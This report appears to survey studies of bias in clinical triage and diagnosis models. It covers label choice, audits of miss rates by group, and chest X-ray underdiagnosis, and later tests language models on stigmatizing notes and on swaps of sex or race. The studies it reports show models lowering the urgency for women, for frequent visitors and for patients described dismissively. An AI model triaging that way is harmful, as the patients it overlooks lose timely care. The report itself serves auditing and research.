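Testing some patients for the illness regardless of suspicion avoids most of these assumptions. Jeong and colleagues compared this approach with a statistical correction similar in purpose to DCEM. When they used blood results from only a random tenth of the training participants, training directly on those results worked better than the correction for detecting anaemia, and as well as it for detecting diabetes and kidney disease.

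The choice of label strongly affected who would be tested. The diabetes model trained on recorded diagnoses flagged 32% of the non-white participants who had undiagnosed diabetic blood sugar. The model trained on blood results flagged 89%, and did no worse among white participants. However, it selected 74% of all undiagnosed non-white participants for testing, compared with 26% for the model trained on diagnoses, and only about 3% of those it selected had diabetic blood sugar. The blood measure, HbA1c, also tends to be higher in South Asian and Black people at the same blood sugar level, so some of the extra cases may not be diabetes.

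For a cheap blood test, a hospital could add a random sample of patients whose doctors had not ordered one. For a risky procedure such as catheterization, it would have to rely on what happens to patients later. Using later diagnoses in place of tests worked fairly well for diabetes, which doctors eventually recognise in most people, but failed for anaemia. Jeong and colleagues compared four labels, and for anaemia, the model trained on diagnoses from the next five years was the best at predicting later diagnoses but the worst at finding people who already had the condition.

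## Auditing a risk model for missed illness

An auditor can use later diagnoses, independent re-readings and tests on random patients to identify people who were ill, whatever their first clinician believed. The auditor can then run the model on their records and count how many it fails to flag. This test can use a different outcome from the model's training label. For a model that predicts admission, an auditor might use deaths and confirmed emergencies in the following two weeks, and should include patients whom doctors sent home.

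The audit has to count missed cases at the threshold the hospital uses. In emergency triage, the most important boundary is between ESI levels 2 and 3, because level 2 patients should get care at once and level 3 patients may wait. An AUC can't replace this count because it measures how well the model ranks patients without using any particular threshold.

For each group g, the false negative rate is the share of ill patients whom the model doesn't flag:

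FNR(g) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = g) = missed ill patients in g ÷ all ill patients in g.

Suppose a hospital's list contains 400 ill patients who speak English and 40 who need an interpreter, and the model misses 80 of the first group and 12 of the second, for miss rates of 20% and 30%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 24% for the English speakers and from 18% to 45% for the others, so the data are consistent with equal miss rates and also with a rate twice as high for those who need an interpreter. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) treats wide, overlapping intervals as a sign that the samples are too small, not as evidence that the groups fare equally well.

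Combining attributes makes the problem worse, because each combination has fewer patients and there are many more comparisons. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) is free software for this kind of audit. The auditor sets a minimum group size, and the program compares each group with patients who differ on every attribute that defines it, so women under 25 are compared with men 25 and over. It then corrects for the number of tests. The auditor needs only the model's predictions, the true outcomes and the patients' details, which a hospital can often get even when the vendor won't release the model.

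The auditor also has to count patients rather than records. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, randomly shuffled patients' recorded race so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. When they treated every X-ray as independent, 52% of their tests for a difference in false alarms were significant at the 5% level, compared with 5% when they kept each patient's X-rays together.

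### X-rays that a model wrongly cleared

Most of what researchers know about such gaps comes from chest X-rays, which a hospital might use a model to sort so that radiologists read the urgent ones first. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained the same kind of image model on three large public datasets, separately and combined. Software labeled the images by searching radiologists' reports for about a dozen diseases, and applied the label "no finding" if it found none.

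The study's main measure is the underdiagnosis rate for a group s:

U(s) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = s).

Here 1 means "no finding", the reverse of the usual coding, so the rate is the share of patients with a disease on record whom the model calls healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues call it a false positive rate, which can be confusing because it is the false negative rate for having any of the diseases. They used one threshold for all patients and gave the models only the images.

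| Dataset | Source | Images | Sex most often wrongly cleared | Age most often wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston hospital, 2011–2016 | 371,858 | Women | Under 20 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | 223,648 | Women | 20–40 |
| ChestX-ray14 | US National Institutes of Health, 1992–2015 | 112,120 | Men | Over 80 |
| All combined | | 707,626 | Women | Under 20 |

Only the Boston data included race and insurance. In those data, the model wrongly cleared Black and Hispanic patients more often than White patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, more often than others. Patients in two affected groups often had a higher rate of wrong clearance than either group as a whole. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid had the highest rates. The National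 Institutes of Health data are the exception, possibly because that hospital admits only patients whose illness its researchers are studying, and because it had few patients over 80.

The groups that the model most often wrongly cleared were also the ones it least often wrongly flagged as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues saw this as evidence that the errors were not just noise, which would have raised both kinds of error in those groups. They suggested that the model was amplifying clinicians' bias by missing the patients clinicians miss and others as well.

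Measuring the share of cleared patients who were ill would have given a different answer. That share was lower among women and young people than among men and older people, because fewer of them were ill to begin with. The choice of measure also affected the results of a contest described in *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity*, where nine models graded lung disease on the X-rays of 814 patients. Judged by agreement with radiologists' scores, only the winning model showed no bias. The runner-up showed bias on that measure but not on two others based on error rates. An auditor should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results, and for triage it should be the share of ill patients missed.

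### Models trained on images and reports

Newer models learn from X-rays paired with the radiologist's text instead of disease labels. A user can check for any condition by comparing an image with two phrases, such as "the patient has pneumonia" and "the patient has no pneumonia". In theory, these models depend less on labels that people got wrong. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, on five datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*.

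A set of 666 images from Stanford allowed a comparison between the model and radiologists, because it has a reference diagnosis from one group of radiologists and separate readings by three others. The model was at least as accurate as these three, with AUCs between 0.917 and 0.938 for three findings. But its miss rates differed more by sex, age and race than theirs did, and most between White men and Black women.

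The direction of this result is more believable than its stated certainty. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁶ for one of the gaps, which is impossibly small for a set of 666 images. The test probably treated 1,000 random resamples of the same images as separate evidence. The set must also include few Black women with any one disease, and three radiologists are a small sample of their profession.

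The larger datasets showed big gaps too. In the Boston data, the rate at which the model wrongly cleared ill women differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. In 39,053 Spanish images, the miss rate differed by more than 5 points between women and men for 31 of 48 findings, and by more than 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults for 45 of them. Some of these figures rest on very few patients. The 100-point gap for breathing tubes in the neck, for example, comes from 163 images across all ages.

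Training without labels did not consistently help. On the Boston data, CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional model of similar accuracy, but on the other datasets the conventional model generally did better.

### Inherited bias or a different mix of patients

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argued that the 2021 study could not show that a model had inherited clinicians' bias. The study's test images and labels came from the same hospitals and reports as its training data. If radiologists had missed disease more often in one group, the test labels would contain the same mistakes.

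Suppose 100 women in a test set have a lung disease, and radiologists recorded it in 70. A model that copies the radiologists exactly misses the other 30, but its miss rate measured against the records is zero. A better model flags 90 of the 100, including 27 of the 30 overlooked women. Measured against the records, it has 27 false alarms and seven misses, so it would score worse in the audit than the biased model.

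Bernhardt and colleagues also pointed to differences in case mix. In the Stanford data, 9% of Black women over 40 had no finding, compared with 21% of those under 40. For White women, the figures were 7% and 15%. If disease is less common in a group, an accurate model gives its members lower scores on average, and a single threshold will miss more of its ill members even if the labels are correct. The labelling software was also unreliable, scoring 0.76 out of 1 on "no finding" against radiologists' own annotations, on a measure that combines missed and false labels. *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) similarly suggests that other differences between the groups might explain the gaps.

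If case mix has lowered a group's scores, the hospital can change the threshold or reweight the data. If the group's labels are wrong, someone has to reread the images. The auditor can start by comparing the model's AUC in each group. If the model ranks patients equally well within every group but misses more of one group, that group's scores are lower overall and the gap comes from the threshold.

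Chest X-ray models usually differ by race in their error rates but not in how well they rank patients. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) reports that a standard model wrongly cleared Black patients more often than White patients, with no significant difference in AUC or calibration. Sutariya and Petersen also found a racial gap in error rates but not in ranking. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models and found no significant racial difference in AUC within either of the two hospitals that record race. However, the rate of false alarms differed significantly by race in 107 models at the Boston hospital, typically by 12 per 100 healthy X-rays, and in 54 models at Stanford.

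A model that gives a group low scores can raise fewer false alarms for that group while missing more of its illness. Among Boston patients under 40, models raised false alarms for a median of 13% of Hispanic patients and 28% of White patients, but they found disease in a median of only 50% of ill Hispanic patients and 70% of ill White patients. The racial differences in disease found were not statistically significant within either hospital, where there were fewer ill patients than healthy ones to compare. The lack of a difference in AUC is also uncertain, because the test at the Boston hospital could typically detect only gaps above 0.08, and the typical gap was 0.06.

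Age explained most of the differences by insurance type. Within each hospital, 116 of the 117 models had significantly different false alarm rates by insurance, but only 18 did when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age. The racial difference remained in 103 models after this comparison. Age differences therefore don't fully explain it, though differences in illness might.

None of this settles whether the radiologists' reports were biased, because the AUCs also use labels from those reports. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) concludes that label noise is probably not a major cause, since radiologists who read the same Stanford images disagreed at similar rates for most groups. But disagreement reveals only uncertainty, so it would miss an error the radiologists share, such as a tendency to overlook the same subtle sign in young women.

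A model can even err in the opposite direction from its source. *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* describes an algorithm that systematically underdiagnosed children from marginalized groups, although the diagnostic measures it combined had overdiagnosed them. The researchers think the high rate of autism in their sample was the likely reason. An auditor who finds a gap between groups therefore can't tell from its direction alone whether clinicians overdiagnosed or underdiagnosed a group.

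Some failures don't follow demographic lines. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) used software to group images by the features a model had learned. On Stanford X-rays, it consistently found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were around 90% and no group defined by the recorded patient data did so badly. These groups matched visual features of the images, not patients' age, sex or race. But accuracy depends partly on how common the disease is, and in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) the share of patients with an enlarged heart ranged from 8% to 61% across groups found this way. The auditor should count missed cases in these groups as well.

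If the threshold is the cause, one option is to set a separate threshold for each group. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining this before retraining a model, although they did not test it. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already pointed out that staff must know each patient's group, that racial categories have unclear boundaries, and that a small group's threshold is hard to estimate. Lowering a group's threshold also causes more false alarms, so an emergency department would send more people in that group for tests they don't need.

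### Filling in the missing diagnoses

Another possible cause is that a model has less data on some patients than on others. Teeple, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, tested this with TriageGO, the Johns Hopkins triage tool that Hinson helped develop. The tool uses the "problem list", the part of the chart where clinicians list a patient's conditions. The model can't distinguish a condition that nobody entered from one the patient doesn't have.

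The experiment used 61,782 visits to the Johns Hopkins emergency department in 2016 and 2017. Teeple and colleagues trained the model in the usual way and made two copies of the test data. One contained each patient's problem list as it stood at triage, and the other contained the list from when the patient left the emergency department or the hospital. The copies were otherwise identical, so any change in the predictions came from the added diagnoses.

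| | Black patients, list at triage | Black patients, final list | White patients, list at triage | White patients, final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for admission | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Admissions missed | 41.7% | 27.3% | 38.5% | 22.6% |
| AUC for death or intensive care | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Deaths or intensive care missed | 66.9% | 58.1% | 70.1% | 57.6% |

The miss rates apply to each prediction on its own. TriageGO combines three predictions, so the whole tool may catch patients whom one of them misses.

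Missing diagnoses made the predictions worse for both groups by about the same amount. The fuller lists reduced missed admissions by 14 points for Black patients and 16 points for White patients, and the improvement did not differ significantly between the groups for any outcome. Teeple and colleagues concluded that gaps in the problem list were unlikely to be causing large racial disparities in this model. Their study, at a hospital where most patients are Black, is evidence against a plausible cause of bias.

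However, the experiment can restore only diagnoses that someone eventually made. At triage, the list was empty for about 36% of visits by both Black and White patients. By the end, it was still empty for 24% of Black patients' visits and 20% of White patients'. Black patients also left without being seen more often (15.1% against 12.6%), and doctors sent them home more often. If clinicians dismissed an illness at this visit and at every earlier one, it is missing from both copies of the data.

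The improvement is probably also overstated. Staff are likely to record more diagnoses for patients they admit, so a long final list partly reflects the admission the model is meant to predict. Teeple and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis without updating sepsis and acute kidney injury, which often begin in hospital, but those are only two of the 1,409 conditions on the list.

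### Leaving race out

TriageGO does not use race as an input, so two patients with identical entries get the same score. This rules out the crudest form of discrimination, but it doesn't make the entries equally complete or the labels equally accurate. The model still didn't work equally well for everyone. Its AUC for emergency procedures was 0.74 for Black patients and 0.63 for White patients, though such procedures are rare and the figures are rough.

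The remaining inputs also carry information about race. At triage, high blood pressure was listed for 22.9% of Black patients' visits and 15.5% of White patients', and a transplant for 1.2% of Black patients' visits and 2.3% of White patients'. Each of these is a weak predictor of race, but a model can combine many of them.

Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CheXzero's internal representation of 480 X-rays, and it identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. Three radiologists looking at the same images barely did better than guessing. This doesn't prove that the model uses race when it diagnoses disease. Still, when Lotfinia and colleagues removed race and sex terms and ages from the reports used to train some of their models, the typical racial difference in false alarms stayed at about 9 per 100 healthy X-rays. Training on equal numbers of images from each racial group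 did not eliminate it either.

Omitting race from a model's inputs can do harm. If the same symptoms mean a higher risk in one group, a model that can't distinguish the groups gives both an average risk, which is too low for the higher-risk group. The evaluation data must include race even if the model doesn't use it, because auditors can't calculate miss rates by race without it.

### Combinations of groups in admission models

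*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether correcting a model for race and for gender separately also corrects it for groups such as Hispanic women. The study used race, ethnicity and gender both as inputs and to correct the model. Its data came from 160,016 visits to the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital.

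One method for reducing miss rates searches for models that are accurate overall and keep the miss rate low in the worst-served group. In the adult data, the average miss rate across groups defined by combinations of attributes was 14.2% without correction, 13.2% with correction for each attribute separately and 12.5% with correction for the combinations. In the children's data, it fell from 10.8% to 10.2%. The overall AUC hardly changed. *FAIM*, which uses data from Boston and Singapore, also reduced combined race and sex bias in admission models without losing much accuracy.

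These gains are small, and least certain for the groups where they matter most. Correcting for each attribute separately gave a miss rate of 21.8% for American Indian and Alaska Native men. Correcting for the combinations gave 20.6%, with a confidence interval of roughly 14% to 27%. The dataset has only 152 admissions of American Indian and Alaska Native patients, men and women together.

The label, hospital admission, is a bigger problem. Doctors admitted White patients at 39% of their visits and Black and Hispanic patients at 14%. Differences in age and illness could explain much of that gap. But if doctors wrongly sent some Black patients home, the audit treats a low score for them as correct, and the correction brings the model closer to the doctors' decisions. Lett and colleagues' method would be more useful for finding patients who were wrongly sent home if a hospital used deaths or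 later diagnoses as the label instead.

### Comparing the model with the nurse

A model with unequal miss rates may still be safer than the triage it replaces. Ashour found four studies that compared an AI model with conventional triage on the same patients, and the model had the higher AUC in all four, by between 0.065 and 0.120. The pooled AUC of 0.874 for critical outcomes was reasonably consistent across settings, with a likely range of 0.80 to 0.92 at a new hospital. Deaths and intensive care stays depend less on the triage nurse's opinion than admissions do, so these results are fairly good evidence that models rank the sickest patients better than conventional triage does.

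Ashour also estimated that, under assumed thresholds and rates of illness, AI triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients in every 10,000 visits but wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more. These figures are projections, as are the review's findings on equity. None of the 27 studies it covers reported an observed equity outcome, so a better average does not yet show which patients benefit.

Suppose nurses miss 35 of every 100 critically ill Black patients and 30 of every 100 White patients, and a new model misses 25 and 15. The gap doubles from 5 points to 10, but the model catches ten more of every 100 critically ill Black patients. Reporting only the gap would make the model look worse than the nurses, and reporting only the average would hide that White patients gained more. The hospital needs all four miss rates, measured on the same patients against the same outcome. It could then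 adopt the model and lower its threshold, instead of returning to nurse triage, which misses more people in both groups.

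## Testing language models that read dismissive notes

The woman with the narrowed artery went home with the words "anxious, likely panic" in her chart. If a language model helps with triage the next time she comes in, it can underrate her urgency in three ways. Its training data may have included so many accounts of women whose chest pain turned out to be anxiety that the word "woman" alone lowers its rating. The note in her chart may also lower the rating, because a past clinician's doubt is now part of the input. Or the model may settle on a diagnosis that is common among patients like her, such as panic disorder, and rate the urgency of that diagnosis instead of her symptoms.

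The auditor has to find out which route the bias takes, because fixing one can leave the others open. Deleting the patient's sex from the input leaves the wording of old notes unchanged, and the model still associates the same diagnosis with young women after the notes are cleaned up.

### Two kinds of test

In a counterfactual test, the auditor runs the same case twice with one detail changed and compares the outputs. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the triage level changes. The direction of the changes matters as much as the rate, so the auditor also counts how often the assigned urgency fell and how often it rose. Because the two versions are otherwise identical, any difference beyond the model's random variation must come from the changed detail. But the test can't show which of the two levels was right.

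An outcome-grounded test compares the model's triage decision with what later happened to the patient. An auditor might take patients who were later admitted to intensive care and check whether a particular detail in their charts makes the model rank them lower in the queue. This shows harm directly, but it requires real records and misses patients whose deterioration nobody recorded.

Many studies instead compare a language model's triage level with the one the nurse assigned. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, which tests models on several sets of triage cases, warns that nurses assigned the levels in MIMIC-IV's Boston emergency records in real time and that some may be wrong. A model that agrees closely with those nurses may make the same mistakes.

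### One doubting sentence

Clinicians often write doubt into a chart in small ways, as when one patient "reports" being in pain and another "claims" or "insists" they are. Wording that doubts, blames or belittles the patient is called stigmatizing language. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* describes how staff can copy terms such as "poor historian" or "non-compliant" from an electronic record into later notes, where many other clinicians will see them. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which doctors who read a stigmatizing note treated the patient less actively than doctors who read a neutral one. Singh's study of the word "obese" on a hospital screen is consistent with this.

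Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on nine language models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, LLaMA-4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5.0. Several of these now have newer versions. Clinical experts wrote four neutral notes, each about a patient with a different condition: sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. They then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with versions that expressed doubt, blame or contempt, but kept vital signs and laboratory results the same. Each model read every version with 128 combinations of name, age, sex, race and, for sickle cell disease, sexual orientation, and chose one of four treatment plans. The least active plan scored 0, the two middle plans 50 each and the most active 100.

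All nine models chose less active care when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single sentence was enough to shift the results, and the effect grew with the number of such sentences. Expressions of doubt lowered the treatment scores most. Fibromyalgia was the most affected condition, possibly because no laboratory test or scan confirms it and the models relied mostly on the patient's own account. Qwen and DeepSeek shifted most and GLM least. The patient's race, sex, age and name affected the results far less than the wording did.

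The experiment tested treatment choices and did not include assigning triage levels. Some of the edits also change the facts along with the tone, which anyone copying the design should avoid. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient had difficulty getting to an appointment and "sometimes requires" more oxycodone than prescribed. In the stigmatizing note, he "no-showed" and "frequently overuses" it. A cautious doctor might reasonably prescribe a smaller opioid dose after reading the second note. The neutral fibromyalgia note calls the patient "understandably frustrated", which is sympathetic rather than neutral. The most active treatment plan is also not always the best one. For three months of knee pain, it was both an MRI scan and a referral to a surgeon.

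For each condition, the researchers tested two fixes on the model that had shifted most. Setting the model's reasoning to high reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and helped less as the number of stigmatizing sentences grew. The main experiment had reasoning switched off or at its minimum, so a hospital that runs these models at a higher setting would probably see a somewhat smaller effect. The second fix was to have the model rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding, with definitions of doubt, blame and contempt in its instructions. This worked less well than extra reasoning, apparently because the models failed to recognise much of the wording that was influencing them.

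### Patients who later got worse

Huang and colleagues used invented patients, so they could not tell which ones were harmed. Jarrett and colleagues addressed this in a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to their medical centre's announcement, UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they took emergency department records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and paired patients who were similarly ill on arrival. Only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. Three open-source language models had to choose which of the two to see first. Given neutral clinical information, all three chose the patient who later deteriorated at rates well above chance.

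*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the team then added a detail to the summary of the patient who was going to get worse, testing 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the choice away from them in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and the effect was harmful in every model and at both hospitals. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies turned the choice away in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

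These percentages are the worst results for any combination of model and hospital, and the models differed a lot. In the worst case, about 94 of every 1,000 such patients would lose their place to someone less ill because of one line about past visits.

The models' use of the label may be justified if frequent visitors deteriorate less often, on average, than other patients who look equally ill. The experiment can't test this, because the researchers attached the label to patients they already knew would deteriorate. If they had labelled the other patient in each pair, lowering that person's priority would have counted as correct. A hospital could check using its patients' true visit histories. Even if frequent visitors do deteriorate less often on average, lowering their priority could harm those who are seriously ill this time, and staff already tend to take frequent visitors less seriously.

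The study also compared neutral and stigmatizing versions of the same kind of history, and the stigmatizing version did more harm in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Again, though, the versions differed in their facts as well as their tone. One pair compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Someone who injected heroin today is at risk of an overdose or a bloodstream infection, which is a reason to see them sooner. That makes the models' errors on such patients hard to excuse, but the gap doesn't isolate the effect of tone. To isolate it, an auditor would have to keep the facts fixed, for example by comparing "17 visits in the past 12 months, reports chest pain" with the same note using "claims" instead of "reports".

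The doubt can also come from the patient's family or friends. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, reports a test of the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched that January. Doctors wrote 60 cases and varied the circumstances, producing 960 responses. The tool undertriaged 52% of the emergencies, recommending an appointment in a day or two for conditions such as impending respiratory failure. When family or friends played the symptoms down, recommendations in borderline cases were much more likely to change (odds ratio 11.7, confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most changes were towards less urgent care.

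Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the test was run like an exam. The tool had to pick one of four letters and could not ask the patient questions, unlike in an ordinary conversation. They tested five other models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their objection applies mainly to the 52%. The exam format explains less of the relative's influence, since the cases with and without a dismissive relative had the same format, although a tool that could ask questions might have recovered from the relative's remark.

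### The likelier diagnosis

Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, tested a case without a chart. The patient describes two weeks of constant headache that painkillers don't relieve, blurred vision, nausea most mornings and seeing spots. These symptoms are warning signs of raised pressure inside the skull. Wong varied only the stated age and sex, and ran each version 30 times on each of three models, for 630 answers. The table shows how often each model sent the patient to an emergency department.

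| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

All three models rated the seriousness of the case at 7 to 9 out of 10, whoever the patient was. The young women who did not go to the emergency department were usually told to make a doctor's appointment. Wong attributes this to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, in which the pressure rises without a tumour or other visible cause. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. Gemini gave this diagnosis to every woman of 25 or 38 and to no woman of 65. It gave the diagnosis to 77% of men of 25 and 27% of men of 38, nearly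 always mentioning a tumour or other mass as a possibility.

The age pattern supports this explanation, since a general habit of taking women less seriously probably wouldn't disappear at 65. But the diagnosis can't fully explain the referral gap. Claude named the same condition for every 25-year-old man and still sent 97% of them to the emergency department. It named the condition for 87% of the 38-year-old women and sent all of them. GPT-5.4-mini gave the diagnosis to 67% of the young women and 53% of the young men, far too small a difference to explain a 60-point gap in referrals. It mentioned a mass for a third of those men and none of the women, so the other conditions a model mentions may matter more than its first choice. Yet Gemini mentioned a mass for 87% of the 25-year-old women and sent none of them. An auditor could separate diagnosis from referral by giving the model a fixed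 diagnosis and checking whether the gap remains.

Wong did not compare the answers with those of clinicians, so the lower referral rate for young women is not necessarily an error, and many of the recommended appointments came with words such as "urgent evaluation". Intracranial hypertension really is more common in young women, which makes a tumour a less likely explanation of the same symptoms. But urgency depends on every dangerous condition the symptoms could indicate, so a model can be right about the most likely diagnosis and still wrong about how long the patient can wait. Suppose that among 100 young men with these symptoms, 10 have a tumour and 10 have intracranial hypertension, while among 100 young women, 5 have a tumour and 50 have intracranial hypertension. The women are half as likely to have a tumour, but 55 of them need prompt investigation, compared with 20 of the men, because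 intracranial hypertension can permanently destroy a patient's sight.

The same reasoning applies to the woman with the tight chest. Panic may well be the most common explanation for women with her history, but she still needs an electrocardiogram. Wong's experiment covers only one set of symptoms, and the models might treat chest pain differently.

### Swapping the patient's sex

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) covered a much wider range of complaints. They built 9,368 short cases from the Boston emergency records, using real vital signs, complaints and medicines but invented first names. For nearly all of them, they made a copy with the opposite sex and a new name typical of the same racial group. Five models assigned an ESI level to each case under four sets of instructions, for a total of 374,275 evaluations. For one set of instructions, they removed the patient's name, age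 and sex from the case.

| Model | Level changed when sex and name were swapped | Level changed when name, age and sex were removed | Ratio of changes against the woman to changes against the man, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

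Young and Matthews decided in advance to treat a flip rate above 5% as evidence of sensitivity to gender, and all five models exceeded it. The table's middle column allows a stricter test. With name, age and sex removed, the two versions of a case should contain the same text, so any remaining change is random variation. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, that variation is at least as large as the flip rate after the swap. Young and Matthews measured random variation directly only for Gemini, by running 500 cases twice, and found that the level changed in 0.4% of them.

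The direction of the flips is better evidence. Random changes should go against women and men equally often, and DeepSeek's did when the identifying details were removed, with a women-to-men ratio of 1.00. After the swap the ratio was 2.15, with the woman getting the less urgent level in about 8.2% of pairs and the man in 3.8%. For chest pain, DeepSeek put the woman lower in 91 cases and the man lower in 10. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was almost five to one. Mistral's flips showed no clear direction, and Nemotron's went against men slightly more often.

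DeepSeek would still pass an ordinary calibration check. At each triage level it assigned, hospital admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. A net shift against women in about 4% of pairs changes those rates by only about one percentage point, too little for the check to detect. If doctors also admitted women less readily than equally ill men, the admission rates would hide part of the error.

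Prompting for fairness had unpredictable results. An instruction to use only clinical severity lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but left DeepSeek's at 2.12. It raised Mistral's flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3% and GPT-4.1 Nano's from 9.9% to 38.1%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced all five models' agreement with nurses, and Gemini put 93% of patients at level 1. Huang and colleagues found that more reasoning helped, in tests that also included Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1. But they turned up the models' own reasoning setting, whereas Young and Matthews prompted for written-out steps, and the two studies used different tasks.

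These cases leave out much of what a triage nurse can see, such as how hard the patient is breathing, and Young and Matthews say that assigning a level to such a text is not triage. The age pattern differs from Wong's. Gemini 3 Flash disadvantaged women over 65 the most, while Gemini 3.5 Flash treated 65-year-old men and women with headaches the same. The versions, complaints and prompts all differ, so a hospital cannot infer from either result what its own model will do with another complaint.

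### Any added line can move the level

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten open models on 352 real visits to a children's emergency department. They added one line of context to each case, such as the family's insurance, housing or language, and compared the triage level the model assigned with the level it assigned without that line. They instructed the models to ignore all such details.

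Before testing for bias, the team ran each model five times on each case. They excluded one version of MedGemma-4B because it gave the same answer all five times for only 3.7% of cases. Of the remaining nine models, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model the team had trained further on triage cases, changed its answers least. It kept its original triage level in 95% of the tests that added race or language, compared with 28% for MedGemma-27B-Text, a larger model built for medicine.

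The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B seems to lower the urgency after almost any reassuring or irrelevant addition. A line about multiple recent emergency visits lowered the urgency of 19.3% of the children and raised it for 6.0%, but a line reporting no visits in the past six months had a similar effect, lowering it for 19.6% and raising it for 3.1%. Commercial insurance lowered the urgency of 18.5% of the children, and a stable home that of 18.2%. An auditor who compared "frequent visitor" only with an empty field would have blamed the label for an effect that other lines also produce.

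Other lines shifted urgency ratings in a clear direction. Mentioning the need for an interpreter raised the rating in 17.1% of cases and lowered it in 8.8%. Mentioning a psychiatric history raised it in 14.2% and lowered it in 1.7%. For psychiatric history, Jarrett and colleagues found harmful shifts in the opposite direction, though in children and with another model.

A model could also pass these tests by ignoring all of its input. Aljohani and colleagues therefore added facts that should affect the urgency level. The retrained Qwen gave a more urgent level in every case when the child was having a seizure on arrival, and in 89% of cases when the child was newly confused. This is good evidence that the model is stable because it ignores the right things. But its training data included more than 117,000 generated cases with levels that nurses had assigned, so it may consistently repeat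 the nurses' errors, which a counterfactual test would not reveal.

### When "Black" raises the urgency

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, took 120 cases from the Boston records and changed only the patient's stated race. They tested models from five families (Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama), first alone and then in teams of five copies that exchanged opinions before a final step combined them. Replacing "White" with "Black" changed the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of single-model answers, mostly towards more urgent care. Llama rated the Black version more urgent 99 times and the White version more urgent 11 times.

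Discussion among the copies did not remove this difference. The team's final level favoured the Black version in all 20 combinations of model and discussion format, by an average of 0.02 to 0.07 of an ESI level. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to moving five more patients in a hundred up one level, which is small compared with the nurses' errors.

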